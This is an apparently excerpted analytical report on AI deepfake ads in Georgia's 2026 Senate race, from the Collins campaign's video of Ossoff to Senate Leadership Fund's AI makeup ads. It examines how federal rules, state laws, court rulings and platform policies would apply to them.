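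In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the act, for a rule on deliberately deceptive AI content. After receiving more than 2,000 public comments, the FEC voted on 19 September 2024 not to write new regulations. It instead adopted an interpretive rule explaining how it understood the existing ones (*Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

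Public Citizen's petition had asked the FEC to go further and apply the impersonation ban to candidates who misrepresented opponents through deliberately false AI content. According to the FEC's formal notice, the proposal exempted ads that clearly and conspicuously disclosed that the content was AI-generated and did not represent real events.

The interpretive rule, which Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues (2024) drafted in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, has no such exception. It treats the statute as "technology neutral", so a candidate who falsely claims to act for someone else commits the fraud whether they use AI, a forged signature or an altered document. The rule binds neither the commission nor the public. The commission voted 5–1 for it, with only the Democrat Ellen Weintraub opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by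 Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

None of this settled whether a candidate whose ad shows a deepfake of his opponent speaking is posing as that opponent. Public Citizen wanted the law to treat such ads as impersonation, but Bloomberg Law described the rule as covering ads that "look or sound like their opponents authorized them". An insulting video on a rival campaign's account does not look as if its target authorized it. The FEC said it would apply the statute case by case.

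Congress could have answered the question but had not by October 2026. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the 2023 Senate hearing, sponsored a bill with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley to ban materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. She also sponsored one to require disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. The Senate Rules Committee approved both in May 2024, but neither passed the Senate before that Congress ended. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban in 2025, but it had not become law.

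On 18 June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a broader bill that would make online platforms remove AI-generated deepfake images if the person portrayed had not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and in September, Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) still described federal legislation as "essentially nonexistent".

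### What broadcasters must run and what they may refuse

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, had been quicker than the FEC to act on fake voices in phone calls. In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay home from the primary. The FCC soon declared AI-generated robocalls illegal under existing law, according to Nover's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia*.

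The FCC's attempt to regulate AI in political ads went less well. In July 2024 the commission's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to propose a disclosure rule. CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*, by lawyers who advise broadcasters, explains that radio and television stations would have had to ask everyone buying political airtime whether the ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, tell the audience.

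Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that the plan echoed a Democratic National Committee initiative and came "at the eleventh hour" of an election. By October he was arguing that only Congress could decide whether to regulate political speech in this way, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024). Former FEC chair Bradley Smith compared the plan to the Federal Reserve regulating political ads because campaigns buy them with money. Andrew Clyde, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced a bill to block the rule, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

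Trump made Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. The commission never adopted its 2024 proposal, though it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. In December 2025, Carr announced plans to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). The 2024 proposal would not have affected the Collins video anyway, because it did not cover social media posts.

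Television also has much older rules, which treat candidates and super PACs differently. The Communications Act requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime and forbids stations to censor what the candidates broadcast. The aim is to stop station owners from choosing which candidates voters hear. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that nobody can sue a station for defamation in a candidate's ad, because the station cannot edit or refuse the ad.

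This protection applies to ads that include the candidate's own voice or picture. Candidates have to appear or speak in their television ads to say that they approve them, so a broadcast version of the Ossoff video would probably have qualified once Collins was formally on the ballot. A station would then have had to run it even if its manager thought it dishonest. FIRE (2024), a free speech group, told the FCC that the agency's disclosure rule would put broadcasters in a dilemma because they must run political ads unaltered.

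Super PACs have no right to airtime. Because a station may refuse their ads or demand changes, it can be liable for defamation if it runs them. Lawyers for a candidate under attack can therefore pressure stations to drop a super PAC's ad. The federal impersonation ban, however, applies to candidates and not to super PACs.

### Three attempts at a Georgia law

State Reps. Brad Thomas and Todd Jones, both Collins supporters, first tried to restrict political deepfakes with House Bill 986 in 2024. The Georgia House passed it 148 to 22 that February, according to Capitol Beat's *Georgia House targets deepfakes in political ads* (2024). Thomas told his colleagues that "fraud is not protected speech".

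The bill created a crime called fraudulent election interference. As the text of the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986* sets it out, prosecutors would have had to prove several things:

- The video, audio or image appeared to show a real person's speech or conduct that did not occur, and would look authentic to "a reasonable observer".
- The accused worked for, or had a similar affiliation with, a party, candidate or political committee.
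- The accused knew the material was false and published it within 90 days of an election.
- The accused intended to deceive voters, either to influence the result or to confuse people about how the election was run.

The bill exempted satire, parody and journalism. The penalty was two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Murphy's column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution gives the bill's window as 60 days before an election, but it is 90 days in the House text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's rewrite of the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 986*, and the 2025 and 2026 versions.

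A campaign could avoid the ban by labelling its ad. The label had to name the sponsor and each person impersonated, warn that the events might not have happened, and disclose the use of AI. Its letters had to be at least 30 percent of the height of the picture. A screen has room for at most three lines of text that size, so the notice could hardly have fitted.

In March 2024, Thomas played a deepfake for the Senate Judiciary Committee to win its support for the bill. The clip imitated the voices of Colton Moore, a far-right state senator, and the activist Mallory Staples promoting the bill, which both of them opposed. The fake Moore asked how "using my biometric data, like my voice and likeness" to support a policy he disagreed with could be somebody else's First Amendment right. The Current GA's *Bill criminalizing AI use in deceptive election ads* (2024) reports that the clip carried a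 disclaimer. Murphy later said the screening took place at a House hearing, but The Current GA's account of a Senate screening is probably right because it dates from that week.

Thomas told the senators that the fake had cost about $50 to make and that a $1,000 one would fool even their mothers. The committee approved the bill 8–1, according to Nover. The full Senate set it aside on 26 March, as LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* records, and it went no further.

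In 2025 the House tried again with Senate Bill 9, which had passed the Senate as a bill against AI-generated child pornography. A House committee replaced that language with the deepfake provisions, and some of the bill's Senate cosponsors said nobody had told them, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The new version made a first offence a misdemeanor and kept the prison term for a second. Route Fifty's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads* (2025) reports that only 12 House members voted against it. During the debate, one representative warned that the bill would not cover deepfakes made before the 90-day period began. The Ossoff video came eight months later, before that period began.

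The Georgia Senate rejected the House's version of SB 9 on 28 January 2026, less than three months after the Collins campaign released the kind of video Jones and Thomas were worried about.

The House then added the deepfake provisions to another Senate bill, which targeted digital identity fraud and had passed the Senate 50–1. PRIA's bill-tracking page *Georgia SB 594* records that the House approved the combined bill 159–6 on 25 March 2026. It was the third time the House had passed such language, and opposition had shrunk each time. The Senate took no further action, and the bill died on 2 April, according to BillTrack50's *GA SB594*.

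The final version of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 594* would have required only a notice that AI had made part or all of an ad. The text would have had to fill at least a quarter of the picture's height for 30 percent of the running time. Breaking the labelling rule would have carried a fine of at least $10,000. The bill also set a minimum of six months' confinement for various misdemeanors committed with AI. The list includes election interference but cites the wrong section number for it, apparently by mistake.

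Lawmakers held back because they worried about restricting free speech, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in May 2026. The House also repeatedly attached the proposal to unrelated Senate bills late in the session, which probably hurt its chances. Jones, who chairs the House Technology Committee, planned to bring the proposal back in 2027.

Voters seemed more willing to regulate. In a Journal-Constitution poll published that month, two-thirds of Georgia Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The question was about AI in general, so the poll did not measure how many Georgians would support fining a campaign or jailing its staff over a video.

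### What other states did

Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes in 2019. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The definition, quoted in TCPAWorld's *Texas Did It First* (2024), covers only videos made "with the intent to deceive" that appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. Offenders face up to a year in jail.

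The short window leaves most of a campaign uncovered. In June 2026 the conservative group Citizens for Sanity published a series of AI-generated ads about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) found most of them still on X on 22 June, more than four months before the election. The communication scholar Zelly Martin told Tuquero that by the time the ban began, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done".

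Other states followed Texas quickly once AI tools became cheap. Two months after the Collins video, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Solender reported that by October 2026, four states prohibited certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some form of disclosure. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana among the states that enacted bills that year.

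The laws differ in who can enforce them. In most of these states, a candidate can sue to have an ad taken down, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Montana and Virginia let people sue over the unauthorized use of their likeness, much as they would over copyright infringement.

Minnesota's law, among the strictest, bans deepfakes of candidates made without their consent and with intent to injure them or influence an election, "with or without disclosure" (WashU Law's *Political Media*). Most other states let a campaign publish nearly anything if it adds a label.

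Arguments about satire can also continue under a disclosure law. In 2026, New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad that allegedly lacked the required label. The candidate replied, as McKoon had in Georgia, that the ad was satire.

### What the courts have allowed

The First Amendment protects much false speech, and it protects political speech most strongly. A state that restricts political speech because of its content generally must show that it has a compelling reason and is using the least restrictive means available. California's law against deceptive election media, AB 2839, failed that test in August 2025.

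Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged a California deepfake law, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and others. Judge Mendez (2025) ruled for them in *Kohls v. Bonta*, writing that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025).

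Mendez struck down California's law even though it allowed satirists to post deceptive deepfakes if they labelled them. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025), he accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections but found that the law both censored and compelled speech. The labelling condition on the satire exemption is a more exact explanation for the defeat than the one in Wiley Rein's overview, which attributes it to a missing exemption.

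Georgia's SB 594 exempted satire from its criminal ban but not from its separate labelling rule, which applied to any ad that realistically depicted something a real person did not say or do. A satirist on a campaign's payroll would have had to cover a quarter of the screen with a notice. Mendez's ruling does not bind courts in Georgia, but anyone challenging the labelling rule there would have cited it.

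Earlier that month, the same judge had struck down another California law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and to take down deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. In that ruling, he relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to the Denver Gazette's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

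California appealed in September 2025. HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page kept by lawyers for the challengers, shows that both sides had filed their main briefs on AB 2655 by March 2026. No later decision is known. Neither ruling concerned AB 2355, a narrower California law that requires political committees to put a standard notice on AI-generated ads.

Minnesota can enforce its ban while a lawsuit against it continues, though no court has decided whether the ban is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked for an injunction to block it. A federal appeals court refused in February 2026 because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

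X sued Minnesota separately in 2025. The court put X's constitutional claims on hold because of the Kohls case but let the company argue that Section 230 overrides the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025). The ban targets people who knowingly spread deepfakes, and X could not point to a case in which it would do so.

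The California and Minnesota rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Mendez threw out a law that gave platforms duties, while Provinzino left in place a law that she thought posed little threat to them. Neither ruling does much to help a state make X take down a video.

### Rules on X, Meta and Google

That leaves platforms largely free to set their own rules. X's published policy bars synthetic or manipulated media that is likely to deceive people and cause harm, but allows satire that does not cause significant confusion about whether the media is authentic. McKoon and his critics disagreed over much the same question.

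In practice, X has taken a "hands-off" approach to moderation under Elon Musk, according to FindLaw. TechStory reported that the company argued in its Minnesota lawsuit that Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, was enough protection. The only known notice on the Collins video was the campaign's own, and there are no reports that X removed or labelled the video or that users attached a note to it.

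Since January 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has required political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Meta then adds a notice to the ad. Google has had a similar rule for election advertisers since November 2023. Its subsidiary YouTube also asks ordinary uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content, and the NRSC's Schumer ad carried a YouTube label for such content.

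Meta's and Google's advertising rules require disclosure but do not stop a campaign from inventing a quotation. They were also irrelevant in November 2025, because the Collins campaign posted its video on X and there is no evidence that it bought ads for it on either company's services.

### The Collins video and the September ad under each law

The Collins video appeared 190 days before the Republican primary and 358 days before the general election. Senate Leadership Fund's first makeup ad appeared 60 days before the general election. The table applies the main rules to both and treats Georgia's failed bills as if they had passed. The relevant bill for the Collins video is SB 9, which would have taken effect in 2025 once the governor approved it. The relevant bill for the makeup ad is SB 594, which would have applied from 1 July 2026.

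| Rule | Collins video, 10 November 2025 | First makeup ad, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal impersonation ban | Covers candidates, but a breach is doubtful | Does not cover an independent super PAC |
| Georgia law in force | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| Georgia's proposed crime | Outside the 90 days | Inside the 90 days, but intent and satire open to dispute |
| Georgia's proposed label | Notice too small and incomplete | No notice |
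| Texas's 30-day ban | Outside | Outside on the day of release |

The best federal case against Collins is that his campaign's video begins with a voice claiming to be Ossoff and goes on to damage him. The case is weak because the video came from an account named Mike Collins War Room and carried a small notice that AI had made it. The FEC also could not have acted quickly on a complaint, because in November 2025 it had fewer than the four members required to act.

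Ossoff could in theory have sued for defamation, though no such suit is known. A public official has to prove that the speaker either knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the campaign knew it had written the lines itself. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that a made-up quotation can be defamatory, but in 1988 it had protected a crude magazine parody of a preacher, which readers could not reasonably have taken as fact. The case would therefore probably have depended on whether viewers could have believed the video.

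Georgia's proposed crime would not have covered the Collins video, which came out 100 days too early. AGORA's *Georgia SB 9 (Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act)*, which reproduces the bill's text, shows no time limit on the separate duty to label. One clause lets the state's campaign finance commission investigate complaints "within 90 days of an election", but this seems to permit investigations late in a campaign rather than bar earlier ones. The notice on the Collins video was tiny and left out two of the required statements, that Ossoff was being impersonated and that the events might not have happened. If the bill had been law, the campaign would have risked a fine of at least $10,000, though it could have argued that federal law overrides some state rules in federal races.

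The makeup ad falls well within SB 594's 90-day window, which would have begun on 5 August. Murphy's column gives the window as 60 days, which would put the ad at its very edge. The bill covered the staff of political committees, and the ad carried no AI disclosure, so it would have broken the labelling rule if the scenes looked authentic to a reasonable observer. A criminal case would have been harder, since prosecutors would have had to prove an intent to deceive and overcome the exemption for satire. They could not have started without a recommendation from the State Election Board. The minimum fine of $10,000 is small compared with the cost of a Senate advertising campaign.

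SB 594's identity fraud section might have been the larger threat. The section made it a felony, punishable by one to 20 years in prison, to use a Georgian's name or image on social media without consent to "mimic" that person with intent to deceive or cause harm. It had no 90-day window and no specific exemption for satire, only a general instruction not to infringe free speech. It is unclear whether legislators meant the section to cover political ads, but a prosecutor could have tried to apply it to them.

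Both releases came too early to fall within the 30-day window in Texas's law. An ad still running on or after 4 October would have fallen within it, because the law bans distribution as well as first publication.

Georgia's election law would have let Collins post the video without a disclaimer, though CBS News Atlanta's report suggested that the disclaimer kept it within the law. That is roughly how the law works in many of the states that require labels. Public Citizen proposed a similar exception to the FEC, but the FEC rejected its petition, and Georgia's Senate never approved the bills that would have made a label matter. The disclaimer could have helped Collins a little if anyone had accused him of fraud or defamation, since it is some evidence that he was not hiding the use of AI.

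## AI ads in Georgia in 2026 and the September ads about Ossoff's makeup

With no state rule to follow, campaigns in Georgia and the national Republican groups that wanted to unseat Ossoff decided for themselves in 2026 how to use AI and whether to tell viewers about it. Most of the best-known ads used AI to invent scenes. None repeated what the Collins campaign had done in November 2025, when it wrote a speech and made Ossoff appear to deliver it.

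### How AI ads spread in the state

The NRSC was the first to run such an ad, releasing one online in December 2025 to coincide with the University of Georgia football team's conference championship game, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. In the ad, two realistic AI-generated sportscasters introduce "the illegals on Team Ossoff", and AI-generated videos show immigrants who had recently faced charges or convictions for violent crimes. Joanna Rodriguez of the NRSC said that Ossoff was "doing everything he can to obstruct" Trump's efforts to deport such people. The columnist Patricia Murphy wrote in the same newspaper that the announcers were wrong to say Ossoff wanted these men on his team, though a critic could try to use his votes to argue that he was obstructing deportations.

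In the governor's race, candidates used AI partly to promote themselves. Rick Jackson, the billionaire founder of Jackson Healthcare, entered the Republican primary in February 2026. The next month he released a four-minute AI-generated country music video about his rise from Techwood Homes, an Atlanta public housing project, to head of a large company. His rivals mocked it, and he joked at a forum that he had appeared in "an awful lot of AI ads". Jackson could easily have paid for a film crew, so he probably didn't choose AI only to save money.

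He also attacked a rival, Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, with a sing-song ad that depicted Jones as Johnny Cash. The scene was invented, but few viewers would have thought it was real.

In April, Clark Dean, a long-shot candidate in the same primary, released the Dean Machine, a chatbot that answers questions about his policies. When asked to be honest about Dean's poor polling, it replied, "If I lose having made that case honestly, I can live with that." Dean had agreed to let the chatbot speak as him, whereas Ossoff never agreed to the Collins campaign's deepfake.

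The ad that caused the most anger came from Greg Dolezal, a state senator running in the Republican primary for lieutenant governor. It appeared in early March 2026, according to the OECD's *Georgia Senator Uses AI to Create Islamophobic Campaign Ad, Sparks Backlash*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents. In the ad, AI-generated Muslims invade suburban Georgia, and armed figures terrorise a woman who looks like Claire Danes, the star of the spy drama *Homeland*. It ends with the words "Keep Georgia Sharia free", implying that Islamic law is about to take over the state.

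Sheikh Rahman, a Democratic state senator, called the ad "pathetic" on the Senate floor and demanded a public apology. John F. Kennedy, a former Republican leader of the state Senate and one of Dolezal's primary rivals, called it "bizarre" and "outlandish". Nabilah Parkes, a Muslim former state senator, said she was so angry that she gave up her campaign for insurance commissioner and ran for lieutenant governor instead. Dolezal refused to apologise and said he wouldn't "take campaign advice from the Democrats".

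Dolezal may have welcomed the controversy. He was competing with four other current or former legislators, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution compared his ad to the provocative "shotgun" ad that had helped make Brian Kemp famous in the 2018 race for governor. In that ad, Kemp held a gun beside a young man who wanted to date his daughter.

AI made Dolezal's scenes cheap to produce. The newspaper judged that two years earlier they would have cost far more or been impossible. A few weeks later he released a second ad that pushed the message further without AI graphics, which shows that he did not need the technology to spread it. Georgia's proposed labelling rule, which the state House approved that same month, would probably not have covered the first ad, because the rule applied to realistic depictions of real people and Dolezal's invaders were imaginary.

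The NRSC targeted Ossoff again on 5 May with a 30-second digital ad that blamed his "open border policies" for letting murderers and rapists onto Georgia's streets. The committee gave the ad first to a conservative outlet. The Washington Examiner's *Jon Ossoff hit on border security in new ad* (2026) describes two uses of AI in it. One shows an Ossoff lookalike standing with supposed illegal immigrants, and the other places Ossoff in front of the Capitol between Kamala Harris and Chuck Schumer. The Capitol image exaggerates a real association, since Ossoff was Schumer's colleague. The article doesn't identify a real event that the scene with the immigrants is based on.

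An NRSC spokesman also blamed Ossoff's policies for the murder of Laken Riley, a Georgia nursing student, by a Venezuelan immigrant. Ossoff had supported the Laken Riley Act, which requires the government to detain illegal immigrants charged with theft-related offences. The NRSC called this a flip-flop because he had earlier voted against an amendment on immigrants charged with burglary. The lookalike added nothing to that dispute, which voters could judge from his votes.

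The NRSC's May ad had no on-screen AI disclosure, although the committee had put small notices on its Schumer ad in October 2025 and its sportscaster ad in December.

Collins does not appear to have released another deepfake, although he had predicted many more such videos. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's May survey of AI in Georgia campaigns described only the November video from his campaign. In October, Solender reviewed AI attack ads for Axios and listed only Senate Leadership Fund's ads in the Georgia Senate race. Ossoff spoke in September of Collins's "deepfake videos", but only one is on record.

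The deepfake did not prevent Collins from winning the nomination. He led the primary on 19 May with 40 percent of the vote and beat Derek Dooley in the runoff on 16 June with more than 55 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ossoff targets Collins’s trucking business in first ad*. Those figures do not show whether the video helped or hurt him with Republican voters.

The nominees began attacking each other within hours, often with the same insults. Mitchell (2026) observed in *Ossoff, Collins kick off Georgia’s U.S. Senate race with attack ads* that each man described the other as born with a silver spoon in his mouth and aligned with an unpopular president. Ossoff's first ad after the runoff called Collins a "lackey" in lockstep with Trump. Collins's campaign had used the same word about Ossoff and Schumer when it defended the deepfake.

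### The first makeup ad

Senate Leadership Fund released its first makeup ad on 4 September 2026. Torpy (2026), in *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation*, an opinion column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, described its star as a "meaty-faced actor" sitting on a forklift. The actor, a real person, complains that Ossoff "spends more money than any other Washington politician on hair and makeup", and adds, "yes, even more than the ladies." He also calls Ossoff a "pretty boy" and tells him to "put down the mascara".

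The pictures of Ossoff are AI-generated. They show him having a manicure, a facial and his hair blown dry.

The super PAC made the ad for television and also posted it on several social media platforms. Torpy wrote that the group aimed to run the commercials during college football games, on the theory that football fans would dislike a man who wears makeup. He described the ad's message as being that Ossoff is "kind of a girly man".

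In the version that Buis transcribed for the conservative Daily Signal, the actor also says Ossoff "voted to raise taxes by two grand, and to tax overtime too". This presumably refers to Ossoff's vote against Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which extended expiring income tax cuts and created a temporary deduction for overtime pay. The first claim is a common kind of exaggeration, since taxes would have risen if the cuts had expired. The second is more misleading, because overtime was already taxable and Ossoff had voted against a new tax break for it.

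In August, Popular Information, a liberal newsletter, had objected to a similar claim in an ad by One Nation, a nonprofit tied to Senate Leadership Fund. Neither tax claim depended on AI. The One Nation ad accused Ossoff of voting for higher taxes on Social Security recipients. The newsletter replied that the law had created an extra deduction for older people and had not changed how the government taxes Social Security.

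### The $2,887 in makeup payments

The makeup story came from the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. *Jon Ossoff Spends Thousands on ‘Makeup Services’* (2026) reported that Ossoff's campaign had paid $2,887 since February to Stephanie Ponder, an Atlanta makeup artist with credits on *The Notebook* and two *Hunger Games* films. The figure comes from his federal campaign finance reports, and Torpy repeated it.

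The campaign made three payments to Ponder: $900 on 28 February, $1,087.33 nine days after an April rally in Augusta, and $900 on 10 June, ten days after a rally in Atlanta. The site acknowledged that it was unclear exactly what work she did, and neither she nor the campaign answered its questions. But the dates and her experience in film and video suggest that she prepared Ossoff to appear under stage lights and on camera.

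Professional makeup is ordinary for that purpose. Tymeka McNeal Juniors, who was a CNN makeup artist for 14 years, told Torpy it was "a technical necessity", especially under high-definition lights. Torpy recalled the story that Richard Nixon lost the 1960 presidential election partly because he turned down CBS's makeup artist before a televised debate and looked ill beside John F. Kennedy.

Ossoff's critics had a better point when they compared his spending with other candidates'. According to the Free Beacon, he had reported spending more on makeup in 2026 than any other federal candidate. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York congresswoman, had reported $1,837.93 for hair and makeup, and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan $320.

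The actor on the forklift turned this into a much broader claim. The Free Beacon had compared candidates' spending in part of one year, while the actor compared Ossoff with every "Washington politician" and gave no dates. The reports describe Ossoff's payments only as "makeup services" and do not mention hair, manicures or facials.

Campaign reports are a poor guide to spending on politicians' appearance because other people often pay. NOTUS's *Republican National Committee Boosts Spending for Hair and Makeup* found that the party committee had paid two makeup artists more than $59,000 between April and November 2025. One received $10,770 a month in September, October and November. Each payment was more than three times Ossoff's total for the first half of 2026.

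The Democratic National Committee had paid nearly $10,900 to a makeup artist who had worked for Kamala Harris. These payments show that a politician can have expensive makeup without any of the cost appearing in a campaign's own reports. They do not disprove the actor's claim, because neither committee is a politician.

The labels in the reports vary too. The Republican committee called its payments "media preparation", so a search for "makeup" would miss them. A candidate's campaign could also pay a video company that hires the makeup artist and includes the artist's fee in its bill.

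Some officials can use public facilities for their makeup. *MAGA Senate hopeful’s ‘desperate’ makeup stunt torched amid blistering ad war* (2026), from the left-leaning site Raw Story, repeated Torpy's example of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had a Pentagon room converted into a makeup studio for his television appearances. Hegseth reportedly applies his own makeup.

The actor's claim is therefore probably true of the payments that federal candidates itemised as makeup in the first half of 2026, but nobody has shown that it is true of Washington politicians in general. The reported makeup payments were also small for a campaign of this size, at about $25 for every million dollars raised. Ossoff had raised $115.9 million by mid-October, according to Semblen's *Georgia Senate 2026* (2026), a page from a website that analyses political ads.

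### Ossoff's demand and the replies

Ossoff held a virtual press conference, broadcast on C-SPAN, the day the ad came out. When a reporter asked him about AI, he called the use of deepfakes in political advertising "deeply troubling" and "a slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate". He said the ad should come down immediately and that Collins should condemn it.

Ossoff added that Collins had himself used deepfakes to try to lie to voters. According to Grabien's rough transcript, he then turned to allegations that Collins's office had misused public money. The makeup ad had given him an opening to talk about subjects he preferred.

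There is no report that any television station or online platform removed the ad. Solender described the series on 19 October, more than six weeks after Ossoff's demand, and did not mention a removal.

Stations could have refused the ad, since super PACs have no right to airtime, but they probably saw little legal risk in running it. The payments were real, and a false picture of a man having a facial is unlikely to harm his reputation enough to support a defamation suit. The accounts of the dispute also don't mention any letter to stations from Ossoff's lawyers, which is how candidates usually demand that an ad be pulled.

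Senate Leadership Fund continued its campaign, and by 15 September it had a new ad mocking Ossoff's vanity. Sam J. (2026) called the ad "a DOOZY" in *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*, a post on the conservative site Twitchy, and thought Ossoff's demand had backfired. Solender counted the makeup ads as a series and quoted lines saying that Ossoff "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up". None of the ads disclosed the use of AI.

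The coverage quotes no statement from the super PAC defending the AI images, and there is no record of Collins condemning or endorsing them. Collins could not legally have coordinated the ad with the super PAC, but he was free to criticise it publicly. Torpy asked Collins's campaign what makeup Collins used, if any, and got no answer. Ossoff's campaign told Torpy that it was facing a desperate opponent.

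Conservatives had a reply to Ossoff's complaint about truth. Buis pointed to two Ossoff ads claiming that Collins "wants to push you off Social Security". In the 2025 radio interview behind the ads, Collins was promoting Trump's tax cuts, which he said would help people to "get off of Medicaid, get off of Social Security" and return to work. Buis wrote that fact-checkers had found the ads took Collins's comments out of context. The ads were not deepfakes, because Collins had said the words, but they make his meaning sound harsher than it does in the full sentence. Ossoff's objection to fabricated images was therefore stronger than his claim to be a defender of truth in political debate.

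A dispute in Mississippi the next month shows what Ossoff might have gained from a state law. On 1 October Scott Colom, the Democratic candidate for Senate there, posted a 19-second AI video on Facebook and Instagram. It showed a woman made to resemble his opponent, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, hurrying away from a crowd of reporters. Like the makeup ads, the video had no AI disclosure and exaggerated something real. Hyde-Smith had recently refused to answer a reporter in a Capitol hallway and asked the police to intervene.

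Mississippi bans digitally fabricated depictions of a person within 90 days of an election if the maker lacks the person's consent and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction* (Arrington, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, wrote to Colom on 23 October and that Colom agreed the same day to delete the video. He said he did not want her to spend taxpayers' money on a lawsuit. He also called the video parody. Mississippi's law exempts parody but does not define it, so a court might have sided with him.

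Under a law like Mississippi's, Ossoff could have asked a court to stop the makeup ads, which appeared 60 days before the election. Senate Leadership Fund would surely have claimed the satire exemption, and because it had more money than Colom, it might have fought the case. Without such a law in Georgia, it had no reason to negotiate.

### The makeup ads beside the Collins video

Both attacks started from facts. Ossoff had voted against the deal to reopen the government, and his campaign had paid a makeup artist. The vote mattered far more to Georgians, so being based on a real expense does not make the makeup ads more honest than the Collins video. The important difference is what each sponsor added to the facts.

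The Collins video is much more misleading about Ossoff's views than the first makeup ad, because it makes Ossoff himself seem to express contempt for farmers and people on food aid. In the makeup ad, the actor on the forklift makes the accusations, and Ossoff does not appear to admit anything.

The makeup ads are more misleading than the Collins video about what Ossoff did. The video shows him only talking to the camera, while the salon pictures look like a record of events. No public evidence shows that he had any of these treatments or suggests that his campaign paid for a manicure or a facial. A viewer who later learned about the $2,887 might conclude that the pictures were accurate, but the payments support only the claim that someone did his makeup.

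The super PAC also disclosed less than the Collins campaign did. The campaign's AI notice was hard to see on a phone, but the makeup ads had no notice at all. Federal law requires a super PAC to identify itself in its television ads, but viewers can't learn from the sponsor's name that the pictures are fake. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI political ad?* reports that most of the voters interviewed by the network's Atlanta station said they could not tell when a political ad used AI. The interviews were informal and don't show how many people the salon pictures fooled.

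Still, the salon pictures were probably easier to believe than the speech. A senator who goes on television might well visit a salon, but few senators would announce that they had only seen a farm on Instagram. Murphy's friend doubted the Collins video because of its script, and the salon scenes contain no equally absurd line. But a false belief that Ossoff has his nails done is trivial, while a voter who wrongly believes that he said "So, who cares?" about hungry families has a serious reason to vote against him.

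Ossoff described both kinds of ad as deepfakes, and they fit the usual definition. But the makeup ads are closer than the Collins video to the caricature he had been willing to accept at the 2023 hearing, since caricatures often mock politicians as vain. A cartoon of Ossoff under a hairdryer would have made the same joke without deceiving anyone. Senate Leadership Fund instead used pictures that viewers could mistake for photographs, without telling them that the pictures weren't real photographs.

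More people probably saw the makeup ads than Collins's video. There is no evidence that Collins paid to show his video to anyone, while the super PAC made its ads for television. By October the super PAC had spent $11.8 million on advertising against Ossoff, according to Semblen, more than the $10.7 million Collins's whole campaign had raised. It is unclear how much of the $11.8 million went to the makeup ads.

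Voters who disliked the November video could hold Collins responsible, because his campaign made it and said so. They could not vote against Senate Leadership Fund, which was behind the makeup ads. If those ads hurt Ossoff, Collins would benefit without having to defend them.

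## How the Georgia ads compare with AI ads across the 2026 midterms

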